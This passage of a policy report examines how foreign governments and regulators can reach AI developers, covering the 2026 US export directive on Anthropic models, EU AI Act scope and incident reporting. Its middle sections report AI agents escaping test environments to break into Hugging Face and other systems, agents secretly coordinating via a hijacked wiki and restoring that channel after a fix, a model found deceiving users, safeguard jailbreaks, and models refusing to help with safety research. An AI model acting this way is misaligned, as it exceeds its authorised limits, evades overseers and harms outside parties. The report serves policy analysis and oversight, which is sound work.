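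The order did not end all access. Constantin reports that two early testers, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA was cut off. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had begun using the model by then or was still settling the terms.

Allied governments appealed directly to the White House. Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain evidently got no special treatment for this. The Commission said that security measures should not discriminate against partners. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Newman (2026) in *EU calls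 for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*.

The G7 leaders were meeting in Évian, France, that week. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" scheme, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Diplomats had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. Macron also led talks on the idea with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump there, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

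On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" on the risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies and agencies. Their foreign employees could use the model too, so a French engineer at an approved company in Texas could use it again before the French government's cyber defenders could. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

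The same day, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says it limited the release at the government's request and does not want such a process to become the long-term default. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI complied without an export directive, though it also expected that cooperating would get the models to everyone sooner.

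The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for government research. It made no comparable promises to other governments, although it hoped the arrangement might be a template for global coordination.

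Europe had to wait longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, three months after the first partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA reportedly did not have. The AI Office's new powers had taken effect five weeks earlier and may have helped, as Regnier had predicted in May. But he attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

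### What a company cannot promise

Anthropic negotiated with the EU for weeks and made an offer, which a letter from the US Commerce Department then suspended. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU consequently had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product. A company cannot reliably promise a foreign government anything that its home state may forbid. This problem is not limited to the United States, since China has also intervened in the affairs of Manus, an AI company with business abroad.

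A firmer contract would not have solved the problem. Commercial agreements usually excuse a supplier that stops delivery on its government's orders, and an American court would be unlikely to make a company pay damages for obeying American export law. This seriously weakens the plan to put safety tests and guaranteed supply into long-term import contracts. Such a contract could still require the developer to keep an older model running, which would have worked in June because the directive did not cover Claude Opus 4.8.

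A legal right to demand access, such as the AI Office's, is stronger than a contract but could run into the same obstacle. Suppose the Office ordered Anthropic to open an unreleased model to European evaluators while the US government required a licence for any foreign access. Under the AI Act the company could be fined, but wilfully breaking American export controls can bring a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Anthropic's executives live in California, so they would probably obey the American law. No such conflict has arisen in public.

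Even hosting Google DeepMind might not help Britain much. The June directive covered foreign employees of the company that built the model. If American export law applied to a Google model, a similar order could cut off British researchers in London from a model they helped make. The British government would then again be asking the White House for an exemption.

Some American analysts expect more of this. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said after the Mythos 5.1 episode that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.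 AISI regained access in October, which counts against the most pessimistic version of that forecast, but the access is no more secure than before because the administration that restored it had also removed it.

### The kinder reading of June

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble and a critic of the directive, thinks many European politicians misread it as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their economies. In *The Anthropic episode*, he points out that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, but American law gave them no obvious way to compel that quickly. They could use export controls at once, but those apply to foreigners. On this account, the ban covered foreign nationals because export controls were the only tool immediately available, and officials were content for Americans to lose the models too.

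If Christakis is right, the episode was safety enforcement, and it was fast. The government heard of a flaw in a model's safeguards, the model was off the market within three days of its launch, and it came back with a stronger filter less than three weeks later. The EU's AI Office has yet to restrict a model. People who want middle powers to work through Washington can reasonably say that no other government could have done this.

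Apart from speed, though, the episode shows little in the government's favour. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of the attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but according to Christakis, *The New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. The government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, so other developers could not learn from the order what their own models had to pass. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

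The directive also concerned a product already on sale. It did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, and by its terms American employees could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company. Chatham House similarly criticizes the administration's whole approach, arguing that restrictions around release do nothing to slow development. The June directive is therefore a fairly weak precedent for enforcing norms on what happens in the laboratory.

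The allies may have helped to reverse the June order. They had a real argument, because the administration also wants the world to buy American AI and so has a reason to listen to foreign customers it might lose. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. The White House at first treated the disclosures purely as a security matter, but once the commercial damage became clear, it declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners. Kerry thinks the June order set off a similar search, and counts some 135 publicly funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries.

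The sequence of events suggests, however, that the allies played a smaller part than the companies. Britain got no exemption. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, and foreigners regained Fable 5 only when everyone else did. Anthropic had meanwhile fixed the reported flaw, worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government, and offered officials much of the access they wanted. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some from large American companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter against the restrictions. The allies' most useful contribution may have been the summit, where Amodei could talk to Trump in person, but a middle power cannot count on a G7 meeting in the week after the next directive.

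Middle powers could ask Washington for an exemption before they need one. American export rules already contain standing exceptions for trusted countries, and the letter of 26 June showed that a narrow exemption requires little drafting. According to Tech Policy Press, the letter lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Washington could put AISI, ENISA and the Canadian and Japanese institutes on a similar permanent list, so that an order against foreign users would not shut out the people checking whether the model is safe. A later administration could still remove them, and the United States might want something in return. But the request is easy to grant, and American officials would gain a second set of testers for the next disputed jailbreak.

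## Can a foreign government reach what happens inside the laboratory?

In 2026, AI models being tested at several American companies entered the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. A test in California normally gives a foreign regulator no grounds to act, because it poses only a risk of harm abroad. This time the harm had crossed borders, so European officials had a reason to ask what had happened inside the laboratories.

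### The incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the break-in to the police without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agent as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. According to DW, the models escaped the closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get help with the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The breach also affected customers in the EU.

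Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta's Muse Spark also entered an outside system during an evaluation, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal analysis, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

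Other incidents became public only because outsiders noticed them. For two months in the spring, OpenAI agents used a dormant wiki from Graz, Austria, to message one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the posts and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known about it for weeks. Six days after that confirmation, according to Cornelißen, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service.

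OpenAI stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). No foreign government is publicly known to have ordered or requested the halt, and it restricted work inside the laboratory more than anything a regulator did in the following months.

### What the AI Office asked

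On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day, Henna Virkkunen told the independent experts who advise the Office that its requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. According to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission later asked the two companies

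- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU had been affected;
- how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices;
- about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

No customer could answer these questions by using the product. The first two also suggest that, months after the events, the regulator had no reliable count of the incidents and did not know which Europeans they had harmed. The experts had warned Virkkunen that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

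The European Commission has prepared to examine models as well as ask companies about them. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the American evaluation group METR, to help it spot signs that a model might evade human control. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give its experts access to a model.

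The United States began its own inquiry at about the same time. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The FTC can ask an American court to enforce its demands without showing that a model was on sale in Europe, which the AI Office may have to do.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that is not on the market?

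Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing. Three parts of the Act support his reading.

- **The research exemption.** Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market.
- **The definition of a model.** Article 3(63) leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
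- **The definition of a provider.** Under Article 3(3), a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the safety duties fall on providers.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they sell it.

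A Commission official gave Euronews a broader reading. The official said that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the EU would want such a rule, but does little to show that the Act contains one. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which hardly describes a break-in. The research exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that does not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is not deliberate.

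The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission better arguments. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Anything the same developer later builds from that run counts as the same model, whether it is built before or after the model goes on sale. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life.

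If the research model that entered Hugging Face came from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale in Paris, the two would count as one model under the guidelines' logic, and it would already be on the market. The guidelines don't cover this case, and a court might reject the argument because of the research exemption. But the AI Office could ask OpenAI about the model's origins, and whether the Act applies might depend on the answer.

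A simpler argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Its provider therefore already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents, since Article 2(8) exempts only tests before market entry. OpenAI would probably answer that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

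The guidelines also cover some internal deployment. They count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that runs part of ChatGPT's customer service might qualify, but one that only helps researchers design the next model probably would not, although it may be more dangerous.

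| Situation | Narrow reading | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale in the EU escapes during a later test | Probably covered | Covered |
| An unreleased model escapes and harms a company in the EU | Not covered | Covered |
| A company is training a model that it plans to sell in the EU | Duties begin at sale | Duties begin with pre-training, but no enforcement during testing |
| A company uses an unreleased model for work essential to its product | Doubtful | Covered |
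| An unreleased model stays in the laboratory for research | Not covered | Generally not covered |

A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to prepare well before the launch. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the model's training compute before the large run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold for systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can also demand records of how the company trained and tested it, so a company that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to be careful before the launch.

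The guidelines do not bind the companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has a good case on Sol under the current text, but a weak one on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The surest remedy would be to amend the Act so that its duties apply when an escape affects the EU. Küsters suggests that the Commission use guidance or the Code of Practice to clarify the reporting of incidents that happen before market entry. That would be quicker, but guidance cannot remove an exemption that legislators wrote into the law.

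American state law already reaches further into the laboratory in some respects. California requires large developers to send its emergency-services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. Illinois lists development itself as a trigger for its law, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in both states begin with deployment. A middle power would need no new authority over the companies to ask California to share what it learns, but Californian officials would have to agree.

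Older laws against hacking do not depend on whether the AI agent that broke in was on the market. If an agent breaks into a server in Vienna, an Austrian prosecutor can investigate. These laws generally require intent, however, and Hugging Face's own chief executive has said he does not think OpenAI meant any harm. In San Francisco, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

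### When must a company report an incident?

The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that signed it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Meta has not signed, so it only has to meet the Act's vaguer standard.

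OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to an earlier report that Euractiv links to. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also filed a report on the Austrian wiki, but would not say when it had received it, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was late. It is also unclear whether any deadline applied. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and did no measurable harm there, and The Next Web points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no damage.

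That is a serious omission, because this kind of behaviour can come before a breach. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the company had found agents secretly coordinating before they reached Hugging Face. It closed the gaps that had allowed this, but a model that was still running restored the arrangement within two days. A regulator that received a report then could have asked why the test was continuing.

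A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to watch the press and research papers for incidents, and to let users and other outsiders report them. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened its own channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Küsters would like AI to have an equivalent of aviation's independent accident investigators, who examine test flights as well as commercial ones. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, while the country that built the aircraft may send a representative and is expected to supply information. The same rule for AI would let Austria lead an inquiry into the wiki, with American officials taking part. The United States would have to agree first, as it did for aircraft in 1944, but it could also benefit,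 since foreign models can harm American companies and agencies.

### What government testers have changed

The AI Office acts mostly after something has gone wrong. Safety institutes can find a problem earlier if a company lets them, but based on the public record, they appear to have done more to improve safeguards than to delay releases.

In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, and it also acted on AISI's findings about the same product. Anthropic has written that American and British government testers found a way round its filters that a simple patch would not have fixed, so it had to restructure the safeguard. The companies like to be seen cooperating, but their accounts describe specific faults and repairs.

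AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later model's. AISI cannot show how much of that improvement came from its own work, and it still defeated the safeguards of every system it tested.

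No developer has publicly said that it postponed a release because of what AISI found. In the autumn of 2024, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and got round its safeguards in most attempts, using techniques that were already public. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. Releasing it may not have been reckless, because its dangerous abilities were still modest. The institutes also said they had limited time and resources.

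The clearest case of an outside tester influencing internal use involved a private group, Apollo Research in London. In 2025 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived its users unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and printed the advice in its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. So an outsider can affect what staff are allowed to run, but Anthropic had invited Apollo in and could have ignored its advice.

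Companies have also released important models before AISI saw them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told *TIME* that it had given AISI access only afterward. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Britain had not received early access even though it hosts Google DeepMind's head office. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing 18 months later. Testers can also be given too little time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

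An institute can study internal deployment without observing it directly. In a study published in 2026, AISI gave four frontier models the kind of programming work they might do inside an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. The results can alert a developer to a model's tendencies, but they do not show the British government which models the developer's staff are using today, or under what supervision.

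### Checking what the companies say

Governments get most of their information about the laboratories from the companies that run them. This was true of the 2026 incidents too. Hugging Face detected its intruder independently, but only OpenAI could explain what its models had been doing beforehand. According to Huxiu, safety experts who looked into the case found that staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue. In Huxiu's view, OpenAI did not face up to that failure of safety culture in its report on the breach in late August.

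Of the claims that November's open letter wanted the EU to verify, computing use is easier to check than evaluation results, because a company can estimate it in two ways that should agree. The Commission's guidelines accept either method and ask for the result to two significant figures. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 16 times the systemic-risk threshold. An inspector can start with the hardware. If 50,000 chips ran for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that rate, the total is

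50,000 × 7.8 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶.

The inspector can then start again from the model. For most language models, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. With one trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 10¹² × 2.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶.

A false figure would have to match the chips, the size of the model and the amount of data. It would also have to match the electricity bill, which would be for about 150 gigawatt-hours, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling. But the calculation can only check runs that the company has declared. To find an undeclared run, an inspector would need records for the whole data centre, and the cloud company or electricity supplier that holds them is usually in the United States.

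An evaluation result is harder to check, because a score depends on the version of the model and how much help the testers gave it. A government can repeat the test if the product is on sale. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market, and to have independent evaluators test it, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Office can therefore compare the company's claims with an outsider's results. It also needs to know that the company tested the same model it sells. A developer could give the Office a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, without revealing the weights. But someone would need access to the company's servers to compare that code with the model in use.

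| Check | Whose consent a foreign government needs |
|---|---|
| Repeat a test on a model that is on sale | Nobody's, beyond an ordinary subscription |
| Collect computing and power records from a data centre on its own territory | Nobody's, if its law allows it |
| Receive a report from an employee | Nobody's, though the employee takes a risk |
| Test an unreleased model | The developer's, and the home state can forbid it |
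| Collect records from a data centre in Texas | The developer's or operator's, and the home state can obstruct it |
| Inspect the laboratory without the company's agreement | The home state's |

The AI Office can fine a developer that refuses its requests, but other middle powers mostly have to rely on the developer's cooperation. A country with large data centres could require basic record-keeping as a condition of building one, which would at least reveal training within its borders. The requirement would have to be light, because the developer could move the work to another country.

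Employees may be the best source on what happens inside a laboratory, because they see what a company leaves out of its reports. Engineers in San Francisco and Dublin can both use the AI Office's whistleblower channel, but they do not have the same protection. California's law protects staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list foreign regulators. A California engineer who writes to the AI Office could lose their job or be sued over trade secrets, and the office could do little to help. California could add safety regulators in allied countries to the list with a short amendment, and the federal bills now before Congress could do the same for the whole country.

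## Do these channels reach Chinese developers?

Most of the debate about holding AI companies to norms assumes that the companies are American, and most of the evidence comes from American companies. Among China's leading developers, Alibaba is a global retail and cloud company that also trains the Qwen models. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) are much younger and mainly build models. All four publish the weights of many of their models, so people abroad can use them without dealing with the company. Foreign regulators have got DeepSeek to change its product, but there is no public record of a foreign government getting a Chinese developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

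### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's app became one of the world's most popular in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, the Italian authority that had stopped ChatGPT two years earlier, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing their data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists breaches of the GDPR's rules on informing users, having a legal basis for processing, keeping data secure and appointing an EU representative.

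OpenAI had blocked Italian users itself and satisfied the Garante within a month. DeepSeek kept its website open to Italian users, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante's order against DeepSeek was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, had more success with DeepSeek. In April 2025 it objected under consumer law that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered binding commitments, which the authority accepted that December. The commitments, set out in AGCM (2025), include a permanent warning in Italian and a full translation of the terms of use. The Italian site would be DeepSeek's first national version. DeepSeek was adapting its site for Italian users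 while under an order to stop processing their data.

DeepSeek also promised AGCM that it would reduce such errors by filtering its training data and training its models further. This is a rare case of a foreign authority getting a Chinese developer to make a commitment about training. But the promise has no numerical target, and AGCM has no obvious way to check whether DeepSeek keeps it. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral also agreed to clearer warnings, so DeepSeek was not singled out.

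South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek was sending users' data abroad without their consent, and that it was sending the full text of their prompts to a Chinese cloud company. At the regulator's request, DeepSeek took its app out of Korean stores on 15 February 2025, though existing users kept access. Over the next two months it appointed a Korean representative, published a privacy policy in Korean, added an age check and let users keep their prompts out of training. In April the regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred, and let the company decide when to return to the stores. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

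Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations only in part. Christakis and Raj write that the recommendations now have the force of binding orders and that the regulator plans inspections at least twice a year.

DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea than in Italy, even though the GDPR allows larger fines than Korean privacy law, so the threat of fines doesn't explain the difference. The Korean regulator's chair said that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and would try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). The Korean regulator also gave the company time and a list of things it could fix. Italy's regulator, the Garante, banned DeepSeek after two days and objected to the storage of data in China, which the company could not change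 without rebuilding its service.

Other European authorities had mixed results. Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its German app or comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek ignored the request, and in June 2025 the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their stores. The Greek data-protection authority asked DeepSeek only to appoint an EU representative, and DeepSeek appointed one in Vienna a week after an interim ruling.

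Christakis and Raj conclude from the episode that access to rich markets no longer gives regulators enough leverage. They cite Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. DeepSeek's chatbot is also free, so the company loses little revenue when a country blocks it. Christakis and Raj's conclusion fits the Garante's order well, but it is too strong for easy changes, since DeepSeek made some for Korea, Greece and AGCM.

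### Bans on government devices

A government needs no authority over DeepSeek to tell its own staff not to use the app. Taiwan's digital ministry did so on 31 January 2025, under existing rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity. On 4 February, Australia's Home Affairs department used the government's protective security rules to direct agencies to remove DeepSeek from their devices. Christakis and Raj list similar bans in South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic. A common fear was that Chinese intelligence services could obtain officials' data.

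These bans may be sensible security measures, but they don't hold DeepSeek to a norm. They set no conditions the company could meet to get back onto officials' devices, and no service resumed on changed terms. A government that wanted to influence the company could instead approve a Chinese model for some official uses, provided the model ran on domestic servers and the developer published its safety tests.

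### After a developer publishes the weights

Banning an app does not stop businesses from using the model behind it. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models. Chinese models processed over 45% of the text on it each week in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024, according to ORF Middle East. One marketplace may not be typical, but large European companies use Chinese models too. Siemens, for example, is building Qwen into its industrial software, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026).

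If a company in Munich downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, its prompts don't have to go to China, which removes much of the privacy problem. But the safety problem gets worse, because anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't see who is using it or for what. If the AI Office ordered a recall, Alibaba could take down its official download and Hugging Face could delete the copy on its platform, but the copies people had already made would keep working.

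Regulators can still impose duties on local businesses that use the model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a European company as the model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU after the developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution. This makes a company in the EU responsible for the model, but it also means a Chinese developer could shift its duties to its European users by adding a sentence to its licence.

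Those users would struggle to fulfil the duties. ORF Middle East points out that a developer can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data and methods secret, so a buyer cannot rule out a hidden backdoor. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry companies are using software that relies on Chinese AI without realising it.

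The best time to hold an open-weight developer to a safety norm is therefore before publication, when only the developer and its home state directly control the model.

### Chinese providers and the EU AI Act

The AI Act is meant to reach developers before they publish a model. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties as developers of closed ones, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. Some of these duties suit open-weight models poorly, because a developer cannot protect published weights from theft and may never learn of an incident on someone else's server.

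It is also unclear which Chinese models cross the threshold. Huxiu equates it with about 70 billion parameters, but the law counts computing operations. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per active parameter and token, that comes to

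6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or a third of the threshold. The model that alarmed so many regulators in 2025 would probably have avoided the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission had designated it individually, as the Act allows. Newer and larger models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 may well be above the line.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed no Chinese developer among its signatories as of April 2026. About 190 organisations, including Meta, signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did. The only Chinese-owned signatory that Huxiu names is the computer maker Lenovo. Huxiu suggests that the developers fear a push into Europe would lead Beijing to restrict the export of their models. They may also see little to gain from signing before the AI Office has penalised anyone.

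Prighter, a firm in Vienna, represents DeepSeek under the GDPR. It is not publicly known whether Prighter or anyone else represents a Chinese developer under the AI Act. Prighter's founder, Mätzler, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. Asian companies were among those that received the office's first requests for information, and some may have been Chinese, but the requests about security reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Mondaq, *AI Round Up August 2026*, 2026).

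### What Beijing already requires

China regulates chatbots more tightly than most countries that worry about Chinese AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. Most chatbots also need a security assessment and registration before launch, a step the EU AI Act does not include. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, developers should assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and their models should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled. Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights.

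| Norm that middle powers want | Chinese rules |
|---|---|
| A check before release | Assessment and registration before a public launch in China |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Visible and hidden labels, required since September 2025 |
| Protection of children and personal data | Binding rules |
| Tests for help with weapons or loss of human control | Covered by a voluntary national framework |
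| Safeguards for internal deployment | The 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the Chinese public |

The overlap therefore covers product norms well but development norms poorly, and even the product rules mainly protect users in China. The 2023 rules do not cover services that a company offers only abroad. The voluntary framework, which regulators updated in September 2025, discusses biological weapons and loss of control, but a developer that ignores those parts faces no penalty. Wong and Fedasiuk describe the framework as another document that emphasizes national sovereignty.

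A middle power that wanted a test for biological weapons would not need to persuade Beijing to set up a regulator, as it would with Washington. But Chinese law could stop a developer from answering a foreign regulator directly. The Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. It is unclear whether the AI Office counts as a law-enforcement agency. If it does, Moonshot could face the same kind of conflict between European and domestic law that American export controls could create for Anthropic.

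### Manus and the control of exports

A Chinese AI company can remain subject to Chinese government control after it moves abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. ORF Middle East says China had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed international AI deal.

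Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, which would usually make Singapore its home state, but China claimed authority because Manus had developed its technology in China. A middle power that attracts a Chinese AI company may therefore host its offices and collect its taxes without having final authority over its future. However, the order concerned ownership, so it doesn't show that Beijing would object if Singapore required the company to test its products.

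China is also tightening its control over models that never had a foreign owner. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to restricted models deployed abroad, but not to models that run in China and are accessed over the internet. Six days later an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

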